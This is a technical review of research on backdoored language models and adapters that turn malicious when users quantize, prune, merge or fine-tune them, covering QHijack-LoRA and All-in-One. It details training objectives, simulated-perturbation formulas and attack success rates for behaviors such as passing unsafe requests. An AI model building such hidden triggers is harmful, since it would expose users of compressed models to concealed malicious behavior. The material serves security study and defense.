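The base weights W never change, so the attacker can run each public quantization method q on them once and store the exact error, Δ_q = Q_q(W) − W. During training, the attacker adds the stored error to W to simulate a quantized base. A layer with input x then computes

$$(W+\Delta_q)\,x + BAx$$

where B and A are the adapter's two matrices, the only part the attacker trains. Quantization changes this layer's output by Δ_q x whatever the adapter does. But the change also alters the input to later layers, where the adapter can amplify it.

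Suppose the first layer of a tiny moderation model has one weight, 0.44, which quantization rounds to 0.40. For an input of 1, the layer outputs 0.44 in full precision and 0.40 after quantization. Suppose also that the adapter makes the next layer compute a request's safety score as 21 minus 50 times that output. The score is then −1 in full precision and +1 after quantization, so the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. A real adapter can combine small differences across thousands of signals, so it doesn't need such extreme weights. The attacked moderation adapter had an overall size (the square root of its summed squared entries) of 14.85, compared with 14.82 for the benign adapter that the attacker started from.

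This works only if the error has a consistent effect on the model. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, found such an effect in models whose weights an attacker had altered. As they added more of the quantization error to the full-precision weights, the models gradually turned malicious. Honest developers also fit adapters to quantization error. *LoftQ* (2023) chooses an adapter's starting values so that the quantized base and adapter together approximate the original weights.

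### The training objective

The attacker trains for four behaviors at once. Clean inputs are those outside the class the attacker targets.

| Input | Full-precision base | Quantized base |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Correct decision | Attacker's decision |
| Clean | Correct decision | Correct decision |

For target inputs, the same text and the same adapter must produce different decisions, so the adapter has to respond to the change in the base. Without the constants that weight the last two terms, the objective is

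$$\sum_{q\in F} w_q L_q^{\text{target}}+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{q\in F}L_q^{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{full}}^{\text{target}}+L_{\text{full}}^{\text{clean}}$$

Each loss covers only the words that state the decision, and is low when the adapter's decision matches the one in the table. The family F has five 4-bit methods: NF4, FP4, AWQ, GPTQ and round-to-nearest (RTN), which rounds weights to evenly spaced values.

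The weights w_q give harder methods more influence. The attacker tracks a running average of each method's target loss and raises w_q for any method whose loss stays above the average of all five. A minimum weight keeps every method in the training. This weighting is a compromise between optimizing the plain average and training against the worst case, as Chen and colleagues did for merging.

Five stored errors don't cover every setting a user might choose, so the attacker also trains on altered versions of them. Each has the same total size as the real error but points in a somewhat different direction:

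$$\tilde\Delta=\|\Delta\|\left(c\,u+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,v\right)$$

Here u is the direction of the real error, v is a random direction perpendicular to it, and c sets how much of the original direction remains. For example, if the error on two weights is (0.03, 0.04) and c is 0.8, the rotated error could be (0.048, 0.014), which has the same size, 0.05. The attacker rotates the errors of RTN, AWQ and GPTQ, which vary with the user's settings, but keeps the exact errors for NF4 and FP4.

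### Results on three tasks

Li and colleagues started from three published adapters, each for a different base model:

- A content-moderation adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack makes it label requests in a restricted category, such as controlled substances, as safe.
- A financial-sentiment adapter for Mistral-7B. The attack makes it label negative text as neutral.
- A function-calling adapter for Qwen3-4B, which chooses the software function that a program should run. The attack makes it replace one function with another.

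The attacker's answers all fit the expected output format, so a program that checks only the format would accept them. The table shows the ASR of QHijack-LoRA and of a simpler attack trained only on NF4.

| Task | Attack | Full precision | NF4 | FP4 | RTN | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | QHijack-LoRA | 7.3% | 70.7% | 91.7% | 72.7% | 94.0% | 47.7% |
| Moderation | NF4 only | 6.3% | 91.7% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
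| Finance | QHijack-LoRA | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 94.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Finance | NF4 only | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 14.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% |
| Function calling | QHijack-LoRA | 0% | 96.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Function calling | NF4 only | 0% | 95.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The benign adapters gave the attacker's answer to at most 10% of target inputs at any precision. In full precision, the benign and attacked moderation adapters both did so 7.3% of the time, so a full-precision test would show nothing unusual, but testing on the quantized base exposes the attack.

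The NF4-only attack largely failed even under FP4. NF4 and FP4 round to different lists of values, so they can round the same weight in opposite directions. In the earlier example, 0.44 rises to about 0.45 under NF4 and falls to 0.40 under FP4. The NF4-only attack also used one loss for each precision instead of two, so the number of methods may not explain the whole difference. But honest developers have a similar problem. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) found that one adapter shared across several quantization settings was much less accurate than a separate adapter for each.

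QHijack-LoRA mostly didn't affect decisions on clean inputs. The clear exception was the function-calling adapter under RTN, which wrongly chose the attacker's function for 14% of clean inputs, compared with 0.4% for the honest adapter. All the clean inputs in the moderation test were safe, so the test can't show whether the quantized adapter still blocks unsafe requests outside the target category.

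The attacker can trade success for concealment by changing the share of training examples that contain their chosen answer. When 1% of examples contained it, the attack success rate after quantization was 37.2% for moderation and 48.0% for function calling. At 50%, the rates rose to 85.9% and 98.4%, but the adapters also gave the attacker's answer about 18% of the time in full precision.

### Unseen settings and tools

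Li and colleagues next tested the same adapters on three unseen settings each for RTN, AWQ and GPTQ. For RTN, they changed how many weights share a scale. For AWQ and GPTQ, they changed only the calibration data, using different samples from the same web-text collection.

| Task | Method | ASR, seen setting | ASR, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | RTN | 72.7% | 31.7–46.3% |
| Moderation | AWQ | 94.0% | 94.0–94.3% |
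| Moderation | GPTQ | 47.7% | 24.7–53.3% |
| Finance | RTN | 94.3% | 39.0–78.7% |
| Finance | AWQ | 98.7% | 98.7–99.7% |
| Finance | GPTQ | 100% | 46.3–80.0% |
| Function calling | RTN | 97.6% | 88.8–96.0% |
| Function calling | AWQ | 92.8% | 85.6–89.6% |
| Function calling | GPTQ | 96.8% | 32.8–65.6% |

AWQ's results barely changed, probably because a new calibration sample barely changes AWQ's error. AWQ uses the sample only to measure the average strength of each input, while GPTQ uses it to calculate corrections for rounding errors. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *AWQ* by calibrating on one kind of text and testing on another. The mismatch raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.5–0.6 under AWQ and by 2.3–4.9 under GPTQ. Li and colleagues likewise found that AWQ's error changed direction least. The AWQ results are therefore weak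 evidence that the attack can handle a truly different error.

The GPTQ results are more informative because calibrating on a different sample of the same kind of text was enough to cut the function-calling ASR from 96.8% to 32.8%. Calibration text from another source might reduce it further, but the experiments didn't test that.

The attack also worked with tools that the attacker hadn't simulated at all, including AutoRound, which learns how to round each weight.

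| Tool | Moderation | Finance | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQQ, 4-bit | 43.7% | 77.8% | 43.8% |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | not tested | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| AutoRound, 4-bit | not tested | 40.3% | not tested |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 12.2% | 15.7% | 12.1% |

The honest adapters' rates with these tools were between 0% and 7.7%. An attacker who publishes an adapter would therefore still succeed fairly often with unseen 4-bit tools, though usually less often than with the five seen methods.

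The low rates under LLM.int8() are unsurprising, because 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller than 4-bit ones. The attacker trained the adapter to stay dormant with no rounding error and to activate with 4-bit errors, and an 8-bit error is closer to none. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found a similar difference without an attacker. In models trained to forget certain texts, 4-bit quantization tended to restore the forgotten knowledge, while the 8-bit versions behaved much like the full-precision ones.

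### What each part of the training contributes

On the finance task, Li and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time. The last column shows how often the adapter gave the attacker's answer to clean inputs for which that answer was wrong.

| Version | ASR, full precision | Mean ASR, seen | Mean ASR, unseen | False triggers, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 1.3% | 98.5% | 74.8% | 2.1% |
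| No target loss in full precision | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| No clean loss after quantization | 1.0% | 99.9% | 89.2% | 9.2% |
| No clean loss in full precision | 1.0% | 98.3% | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| No extra weight for harder methods | 1.7% | 99.4% | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| No rotation of errors | 0% | 99.1% | 43.2% | 1.4% |

Rotating the errors barely changed the mean ASR for seen settings but raised it from 43.2% to 74.8% for unseen ones. The benefit may be larger for the methods whose errors change most. AWQ accounts for three of the nine unseen settings. If its ASR stayed near 99% without rotation, RTN and GPTQ must have averaged about 15%, compared with 63% in the full attack.

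Removing the target loss in full precision turned the adapter into an ordinary persistent backdoor, which worked almost equally well in every setting. Staying dormant in full precision therefore made the attack less reliable in unseen settings. Giving harder quantization methods more weight raised the lowest ASR among the five methods for moderation and function calling. For finance, where the attack already worked well with every method, it lowered ASR but also slightly reduced false triggers.

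### Quantizing the base, the adapter or the merged weights

The results so far use a quantized base with a full-precision adapter, Q(W) + BA. A user could also quantize the adapter separately, giving Q(W) + Q(BA), or merge it into the full-precision base and quantize the result, giving Q(W + BA). Li and colleagues compared these options for QHijack-LoRA and for an adapter version of earlier quantization attacks. The table shows the mean ASR over the five methods.

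| Task | Attack | Q(W) + BA | Q(W) + Q(BA) | Q(W + BA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | QHijack-LoRA | 75.3% | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Moderation | Earlier design | 15.7% | 94.0% | 23.3% |
| Finance | QHijack-LoRA | 98.5% | 98.3% | 42.7% |
| Finance | Earlier design | 1.7% | 87.1% | 0.4% |
| Function calling | QHijack-LoRA | 94.4% | 94.2% | 62.6% |
| Function calling | Earlier design | 0% | 48.5% | 0% |

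The earlier design relies on rounding the attacker's own weights, so it rarely works when the user quantizes only the base model. Rounding the adapter as well makes little difference to QHijack-LoRA, because it relies on the error from quantizing the base model.

Merging the adapter into the base model before quantization reduced QHijack-LoRA's average attack success rate (ASR), but the effect depended on the quantization method. For function calling, ASR after merging was 98.4% under RTN and 1.6% under AWQ. For moderation, AWQ again reduced ASR the most, to 19.0%.

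Merging can help partly because rounding distorts the adapter's changes. Suppose the allowed values in a block are 0.40 apart and the adapter adds 0.01 to every weight. If the adapter stays separate, each quantized weight still gets the full 0.01. After merging, most weights round to the same value as before, while about one in 40 crosses a rounding boundary and moves by 0.40. The average change is about the same, but the adapter's precise pattern becomes much noisier.

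Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this distortion in a benign adapter. Merging it into a model stored partly in 8-bit and partly in 4-bit formats removed 93% of the update, and what remained pointed mostly in another direction. Their adapter was roughly 100 times smaller than the attacked ones by overall size, so QHijack-LoRA probably loses much less of its update.

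Merging can also change the error that the adapter learned to respond to, which may explain the difference between RTN and AWQ. Under RTN, only a group's largest weight determines its scale, so small changes to the other weights leave most of the rounding unchanged. AWQ searches for scaling factors that best preserve each layer's outputs. Merging changes both the weights and the signals used in that search, and a new factor can change how a whole column of weights rounds. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

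Users have a reason to merge, since a separate adapter slows the model down. In one test in *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it increased the time needed to generate text by 24%. But if the base is already in 4 bits, its weights sit exactly on allowed values, so the adapter's small additions are more likely to be rounded away than if the user had merged before quantization. In another test in the paper, merging into a 4-bit base lowered a benign adapter's accuracy at classifying banking questions from 93.0% to 55.6%. This might weaken a malicious adapter too, but the user would lose much of the skill they downloaded the adapter for.

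## One model that turns malicious under quantization, pruning or merging

Each attack described so far targets one kind of transformation, while the attack in *All-in-One* targets three: quantization, pruning and merging. The attacker releases a language model that behaves normally but is meant to turn malicious when someone applies any one of thirteen common methods.

### Why the earlier attacks don't combine

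An interval attack on quantization lets every weight move, but only within a narrow range that rounds to the same malicious result. The pruning attack by Egashira and colleagues puts the malicious behavior in high-scoring weights and the correction in low-scoring ones, without limiting how far either can move. An attacker could try to combine the two by keeping the correction in the low-scoring weights and within their rounding ranges. That would leave very little room to hide the behavior, and it wouldn't help with merging, where the result depends on someone else's model.

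Zhan and colleagues call these mechanisms incompatible, though they don't report trying to combine them. They did test attacks under transformations other than the ones they were made for, and found that the outlier attack almost never activated under Wanda pruning and the pruning attack rarely activated under NF4.

*All-in-One* reports no known earlier attacks on language models that exploit merging, but there were at least two from the same year. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that undermines the safety training of merged models. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious model can plant a backdoor in a merged model or make it easier to jailbreak. *All-in-One* is new in using a single model that turns malicious under quantization or pruning as well as merging.

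### Replacing real transformations with simulated ones

The attack uses the objective given at the start, a benign loss on the released weights plus a malicious loss after each transformation. Users can choose among far too many tools and settings for the attacker to run them all at every training step, and rounding gives no useful gradient. The attacker therefore replaces each transformation T with a simulated perturbation δ that they add to the weights:

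$$T(\theta)\approx\theta+\delta_T$$

The attacker uses four kinds of perturbation, one each for quantization, unstructured pruning, structured pruning and merging. At every step, they draw new perturbations, add each to a copy of the current weights, and compute the malicious loss on that copy. They then use the resulting gradients to update the original weights. FAB uses the same shortcut for fine-tuning.

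For quantization, the perturbation is random noise from a bell curve:

$$\delta^{(l)}_{\text{quant}}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_l^2)$$

Here l is the layer, and σ_l is proportional to the typical size of that layer's weights, because larger weights lead to larger rounding errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, typical weights are up to 3.9 times as large in one layer as in another, so a single noise level would be wrong for many layers. Zhan and colleagues measured the actual rounding errors from NF4, FP4, GPTQ and GGUF Q4_K_M, and a bell curve closely fit the errors from all four.

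This shows that the simulated errors have realistic sizes, but not that real errors on different weights are unrelated, as they are in the simulation. GPTQ and AWQ are designed to preserve the model's outputs, so their errors should disturb those outputs less than noise of the same size. That may be why the attack was more reliable under NF4 and FP4, which simply round the weights.

For unstructured pruning, the perturbation removes the smallest weights:

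$$\delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}-W_{ij} & \text{if } |W_{ij}|\le t_\rho\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cutoff t_ρ is set so that a share ρ of the layer's weights falls below it. In the block 0.80, −0.30, 0.10, 0.44, pruning at 50% sparsity zeroes −0.30 and 0.10, so the perturbation is 0, 0.30, −0.10, 0. The attacker varies ρ at random because the user chooses the sparsity.

This is exactly what magnitude pruning does, and more than 90% of the weights that Wanda and SparseGPT remove are ones that magnitude pruning also removes. In the layers that Zhan and colleagues examined most closely, the rank correlation between each algorithm's scores and the weights' sizes was 0.91–0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. The simulation leaves out SparseGPT's adjustment of the remaining weights, a step that had already weakened the specialized pruning attack.

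Structured pruning, in these tests, removes whole transformer blocks, the similar units that a language model stacks on top of one another. ShortGPT deletes the blocks with the least influence on the model's internal signals, and LaCo collapses several consecutive blocks into one. The attacker simulates both by dropping blocks at random:

$$\delta^{(l)}=-z_l\,\theta^{(l)}$$

where θ^(l) is the weights of block l, and z_l is 1 if the attacker drops the block and 0 if not.

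The blocks are random because it is hard to predict which ones a user will remove. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) compared seven search methods for choosing blocks to remove from three models. Searches that scored the pruned models on predicting web text mostly removed neighboring blocks in the middle and later parts, while searches that scored them on common-sense questions removed more scattered blocks. The choice of test mattered more than the search method.

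Even the amount of calibration data can change which blocks are removed. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024), going from one calibration sample to 30 changed four of the eight blocks removed from Llama-3.1-8B. The same results show pruning that Zhan and colleagues' simulation doesn't cover. They drop blocks only from the second half of the model, where they say pruning methods most often remove them, but in the runs with 1, 5, 10 and 30 samples, all but one of the removed blocks were in the first half.

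### Why merging activates the attack

For merging, suppose the attacker's model differs from the base by Δ₁ and the other model differs from it by Δ₂. A user who gives the attacker's model a share α of the merge changes the released weights by

$$-(1-\alpha)\Delta_1+(1-\alpha)\Delta_2$$

In the earlier merging example, a weight was 0.50 in the base, 0.80 in one fine-tune and 0.40 in the other, and an equal merge gave 0.60. If the attacker released the first fine-tune, merging lowers the weight by 0.20. Of this, 0.15 comes from halving the attacker's own change and 0.05 from the other model. The attacker can calculate the first part for any ratio but can't know the second, so they replace it with noise ε:

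$$\delta_{\text{merge}}=-(1-\alpha)(\theta-\theta_0)+\varepsilon$$

where θ₀ is the base model's weights.

Zhan and colleagues give no measurements showing that this noise resembles another model's changes, and a result from Chen and colleagues suggests that random changes are a poor substitute. They trained one version of their merging attack against random low-rank changes, without searching for the changes most likely to suppress the backdoor. After merging, this version succeeded at most 12.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 93–94% when they included the search.

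Shrinking the attacker's own update probably matters more in *All-in-One*, because the random changes in that version of Chen and colleagues' attack don't simulate it. Shrinking the update can trigger malicious behavior because a network's layers interact. Suppose α is the fraction of the update that remains, and a planted change in one layer raises a malicious score in proportion to α. The correction hiding it depends on the product of changes in two layers, so its effect is proportional to α². If the total score is 4α − 5α² and the model misbehaves above 0.5, the base model (α = 0) scores 0 and the released model (α = 1) scores −1, so both behave well. An equal merge of the two (α = 0.5) scores 0.75 and misbehaves.

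The tests of merging ratios fit this explanation. With Task Arithmetic, which adds each model's weighted changes to the base model, Llama mentioned McDonald's in every answer when the attacked model's share was 20% or 40%. The rate fell to 77% at a share of 60% and to 61% at 80%. An ordinary persistent backdoor would instead weaken as the attacked model's share fell. The choice of partner model made little difference. The rate was 90–99% with four other public fine-tunes of Llama, including one for calling software functions and one for evaluating other models' answers.

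### Results under thirteen methods

Zhan and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. They planted three behaviors: helping with unsafe requests, mentioning McDonald's, and answering in Chinese when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained one attacked model for each combination of model and behavior and applied each of the thirteen methods to it separately, for 156 results. The pruning tests removed either 20% of the individual weights or three blocks (about a tenth of the model). The merging tests gave equal weight to the attacked model and a public fine-tune of the same base. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASR) among the four models.

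| Method | Helps with unsafe requests | Mentions McDonald's | Answers in Chinese when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–13% | 0–7% | 0–8% |
| NF4 | 71–90% | 89–98% | 73–95% |
| FP4 | 89–96% | 95–98% | 90–97% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 45–93% | 17–98% | 65–95% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 28–59% | 33–96% | 52–89% |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 11–46% | 10–95% | 38–91% |
| Magnitude pruning | 90–95% | 97–99% | 91–97% |
| Wanda | 9–94% | 25–92% | 45–54% |
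| SparseGPT | 29–83% | 15–39% | 20–71% |
| ShortGPT | 73–95% | 4–19% | 16–85% |
| LaCo | 65–81% | 5–36% | 0–26% |
| Task Arithmetic | 94–98% | 95–100% | 90–96% |
| TIES | 49–97% | 1–98% | 92–97% |
| DARE | 11–93% | 24–99% | 18–96% |

The paper's headline result is an ASR of at least 20% in 137 of the 156 settings. One more setting rounds to 20%. Unattacked models never mentioned McDonald's or answered in Chinese, so 20% is clear evidence of an attack for those behaviors. But a model can reach this threshold and still answer normally four times out of five. With a threshold of 50%, the count falls to 107. Only three of the twelve attacked models exceeded 20% under all thirteen methods.

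The threshold is harder to interpret for unsafe requests, because a transformation can weaken refusals without any attack. Zhan and colleagues don't report how unattacked models behaved after each transformation. In the earlier pruning study, an unattacked Llama helped with 6–9% of harmful requests after pruning removed 20% of its weights, though that study scored answers more strictly. The attacked Llama helped with far more, 83–95%, under the same three algorithms.

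There is no such comparison for removing blocks, which can do more damage. Kim and colleagues found that removing seven blocks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on reasoning tests from 76% to 58–62%. Removing three should do less harm, but the looser scoring in *All-in-One* could count a confused answer from a damaged model as a success. After pruning with ShortGPT, the attacked models helped with 73–95% of unsafe requests but mentioned McDonald's in at most 19% of answers. Part of the 73–95% may therefore come from the pruning itself.

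Ten of the 19 results at or below 20% were for ShortGPT or LaCo. The others are hard to predict from the method alone. After GGUF quantization, Phi-4-mini mentioned McDonald's in 95% of its answers and Qwen3-4B did so in 10%. The attack on Qwen3-4B also failed under TIES, where the rate fell from 5% before merging to 1%. The paper mentions only one case where the transformation didn't raise ASR, but its full results show two. The other is Phi-4-mini under LaCo, which severely damages that model even without an attack.

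The trigger usually worked as intended. In 48 of the 52 tests, the transformed model answered in Chinese at most 3% of the time without the trigger. The clearest exception was Phi-4-mini after AWQ, which answered in Chinese 54% of the time with the trigger and 45% without it. That result counts as one of the 137 successes, but anyone using the model would soon notice the Chinese answers.

### What the attack loses by covering so many methods

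Zhan and colleagues trained models with only one of the four simulated perturbations to see what each contributes. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the McDonald's behavior, as in most of their further tests.

| Perturbation used in training | No transformation | NF4 | Wanda, 20% | ShortGPT | Task Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (quantization) | 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small weights removed | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
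| Blocks dropped | 5% | 26% | 20% | 74% | 2% |
| Merging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 1% | 97% | 47% | 5% | 100% |

With three of the perturbations, the behavior appeared only under the matching kind of transformation. For example, a model trained to respond to noise didn't respond at all when pruning with Wanda removed a fifth of its weights. Dropping blocks had a broader effect. Zhan and colleagues suspect that it makes a model sensitive to damage in general, and that quantization and pruning cause a milder form of the same damage.

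Combining the perturbations lowered ASR most under ShortGPT, from 74% to 5%. Training gave dropped blocks less influence than the other perturbations because their loss was less stable. Giving dropped blocks more influence might raise ASR under ShortGPT and lower it elsewhere, but the paper doesn't test this.

Zhan and colleagues say that each single-perturbation attack did better than the combined attack on the method it targeted. That is true for ShortGPT and, by a small margin, for Wanda. But the two attacks did equally well under Task Arithmetic, and the combined attack did better under NF4.

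A comparison with the specialized pruning attack also gives mixed results. The table shows both attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with 20% of the weights removed.

| Behavior | Attack | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | Pruning only | 92% | 93% | 22% |
| Unsafe requests | Combined | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| McDonald's | Pruning only | 94% | 64% | 9% |
| McDonald's | Combined | 98% | 47% | 15% |

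The combined attack did much better under SparseGPT for unsafe requests. Its looser scoring may explain part of this gap, but it also doesn't rely on a small set of correcting weights whose effect SparseGPT could restore. For McDonald's under Wanda, the specialized attack has a larger advantage than the table shows, because Egashira and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text, and the combined attack's ASR with that text was 27% rather than 47%.

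The attack can also make the released model less capable. The next table gives the attacked models' average scores on five benchmarks, as a percentage of the original models' scores.

| Behavior | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| Triggered Chinese | 90.6% | 97.0% |
| McDonald's | 101.0% | 98.9% |

Two of the Llama versions lost more in coding than they did on average. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the original scored 63.4%. The version prepared to help with unsafe requests scored 51.8%, and the version with the Chinese trigger scored 47.6%. Someone choosing a coding model could reject either one for its low score without suspecting an attack. The McDonald's version scored 62.8%, so its coding score would give a user no reason to avoid it.

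After NF4, GPTQ or Wanda, the McDonald's version's average score for general ability was still 98–99% of what the original scored after the same transformation. The attack therefore doesn't work by damaging the model's general ability, at least for this behavior and these methods.

### How the user's settings change the result

With NF4, ASR was 97–98% for every group size (the number of weights that share a scale) from 32 to 256. With GPTQ and Wanda, ASR depended much more on the settings. The table again shows how often the attacked Llama mentioned McDonald's.

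| Method | Setting | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 2-bit | 59% |
| GPTQ | 3-bit | 99% |
| GPTQ | 4-bit | 16% |
| GPTQ | 8-bit | 3% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Calibrated on C4 (web text) | 16% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Calibrated on Dolly (instructions) | 82% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Calibrated on Wikipedia text | 94% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Calibrated on the Pile (mixed text) | 95% |
| Wanda | 10% sparsity | 2% |
| Wanda | 20% sparsity | 47% |
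| Wanda | 30% or 50% sparsity | 98% |
| Wanda, 20% | Four calibration sets | 27–65% |

Changing only the calibration text raised ASR under 4-bit GPTQ from 16% to as much as 95%. The error from 4-bit GPTQ may be close to the smallest that turns this model malicious, so a small difference between calibration sets could determine whether the attack works. The jump from 16% at 4 bits to 99% at 3 bits fits this explanation. The main results used C4, the least favorable of the four sets for the attacker, so they probably understate how well the attack works on Llama under GPTQ.

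Zhan and colleagues attribute their attack's failure at 8 bits to rounding errors too small to trigger the malicious behavior. QHijack-LoRA and FAB were also largely ineffective at 8 bits.

Wanda's results have a similar explanation. The attacker simulated sparsities between 20% and 50%, so 10% was outside that range and 20% was at its lower end. All the unstructured pruning in the main results was at 20%. Heavier pruning would probably trigger the behavior more often, but it would also make the model worse.

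### Methods the attacker didn't simulate

Zhan and colleagues also applied six compression methods that the attacker hadn't planned for. Five of them activated the McDonald's behavior in Llama almost completely.

| Method | How it compresses the model | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ASVD | Low-rank approximation | 96% |
| SVD-LLM | Low-rank approximation | 99% |
| Dobi-SVD | Low-rank approximation | 99% |
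| BitDelta | Stores a fine-tune's changes to its base in one bit per weight | 98% |
| SliceGPT | Rotates weight matrices and removes the least important rows and columns | 99% |
| LLM-Pruner | Removes groups of weights that depend on one another | 15% |

These results are broader than the earlier ones on unseen settings, which mostly varied a method the attacker had simulated. But three of the five successes use the same basic technique, so they aren't independent evidence. BitDelta also partly resembles the simulated merging, because both alter the attacker's changes to the base model. LLM-Pruner is another form of structured pruning, the kind of transformation on which the combined attack did worst.

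Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a general sensitivity to changes in its weights. The results for 8-bit GPTQ and 10% Wanda suggest that it is sensitive only to changes above a certain size. Training on the perturbations together also seems necessary, since most models trained on only one didn't respond to the other transformations. The paper doesn't report whether the single-perturbation models respond to the six unseen methods, so it doesn't show which perturbation makes the attack transfer to them.

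Fine-tuning wasn't among the simulated transformations either, and its effect depended on the data. After 100 steps of full fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, Llama mentioned McDonald's in 71% of its answers. The rate peaked at 73% and fell to 46% after 1,500 steps. The model with the Chinese trigger was more stable. Its ASR was 93% after 100 steps and 88% after 1,500. When the fine-tuning data was CodeAlpaca, a collection of coding instructions with answers, the McDonald's behavior never appeared. The Chinese trigger worked up to 14% of the time after 200 steps and not at all from step 400 onward.

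The difference may come from the data's format. CodeAlpaca trains the model to give ordinary answers to instructions, which works against both behaviors, while Wikipedia text contains no instructions to answer. Gloaguen and colleagues gave a similar reason for FAB's failures on general instructions. Two datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, and Zhan and colleagues leave open which data activates the attack.

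### Adding outliers

Outliers in a model make rounding errors larger. To make the attack work at higher precision, Zhan and colleagues therefore started from a model that contained outliers from their earlier quantization attack, and trained it with all four perturbations. The table compares the results for Llama and the McDonald's behavior.

| Starting model | GPTQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | INT8 | NF4 | Wanda, 20% | Task Arithmetic |
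|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 17% | 3% | 15% | 97% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama with outliers | 94% | 20% | 78% | 85% | 91% | 43% |

The outliers greatly improved the attack under 4-bit GPTQ and INT8, a simpler 8-bit method. They also nearly doubled its success under Wanda, although outlier injection on its own had almost no effect there. But ASR under Task Arithmetic fell by more than half, which the paper doesn't explain. The outliers would therefore help an attacker who expects users to quantize the model, but hurt one who expects them to merge it with Task Arithmetic. The paper doesn't report this model's benchmark scores or its results under the other merging and block-removal methods.

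## What choosing the transformation at random or in secret protects against

A user might pick the transformation at random, or keep the choice secret, so that the attacker can't prepare for it. How much this helps depends on how many transformations the attack already covers and how well it works on each. The table compares the eight cases, where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest attack success rates (ASRs) within the family of transformations the attacker planned for.

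| Case | Family covered | What the attacker must know | Best ASR | Worst ASR | Unseen transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images (EOT) | Random changes to an image | The model and the odds of each change | 96% | 83% | 82% for photographs of a 3D-printed turtle |
| Backdoor that survives fine-tuning (RIPPLe with embedding surgery) | Fine-tuning for one task | The user's dataset or a similar one | 100% | 63% | 50–100% on unseen datasets |
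| Quantization-activated image backdoor (Qu-ANTI-zation) | Several bit-widths | How the software sets its scales | 100% | 31% | About 25% and 99% with two other quantizers |
| Interval attack on language models (2024) | LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 | The exact rounding rule of each method | 75% | 66% | No guarantee |
| Pruning-activated attack | Three pruning algorithms | Roughly which weights score lowest | 99.5% | 2% | 8% under NF4 |
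| Fine-tuning-activated attack (FAB) | Many fine-tuning recipes | A general dataset, not the user's own | 44% | 0.2% | 92% under 4-bit quantization, 0.4% under 8-bit |
| Malicious adapter (QHijack-LoRA) | Five 4-bit quantization methods | The base model and the public tools | 100% | 48% | 25–99.7% with unseen settings, 12–16% at 8 bits |
| *All-in-One* | Thirteen methods of quantization, pruning and merging | The rough form of each weight change | 100% | 5% | 96–99% for five methods, 15% for a sixth |

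These figures come from different models and behaviors, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The two rates for adversarial images are averages, one for photographs and one for simulated 3D objects. The figures in the interval, pruning, FAB and *All-in-One* rows all measure mentions of McDonald's.

Three of the attacks almost failed under at least one transformation in their own family. A user who happened to choose that transformation would have been fairly safe, so a random or secret choice can offer some protection. But the user doesn't know which transformation that is, so they would have to choose it by chance.

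### The average over a random draw

Let a(T) be the attack success rate after transformation T, and let p(T) be the probability that the defender draws T. The expected success rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\sum_{T} p(T)\,a(T)$$

The expected rate is a weighted average of the a(T) values, so it can't be lower than the smallest one. If a(T) is at least t for every transformation in the draw, no choice of probabilities brings the expected rate below t. A defender who knew every a(T) wouldn't need randomness, because always using the transformation with the lowest a(T) would do at least as well.

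Some attacks have a high t, about 66% for the 2024 interval attack on Gemma-2b and about 94% for the financial adapter in the QHijack-LoRA experiments, so no random choice among the planned methods could bring the expected rate below those figures.

*All-in-One* has a much lower t, so the average is more informative. The table lists Zhan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B under each of the thirteen methods, and the average for a defender who picks one of them with equal odds.

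| Method | Helps with unsafe requests | Mentions McDonald's | Answers in Chinese when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| FP4 | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 45% | 17% | 95% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 53% | 86% | 89% |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| Magnitude pruning | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Wanda | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| SparseGPT | 83% | 15% | 71% |
| ShortGPT | 95% | 5% | 50% |
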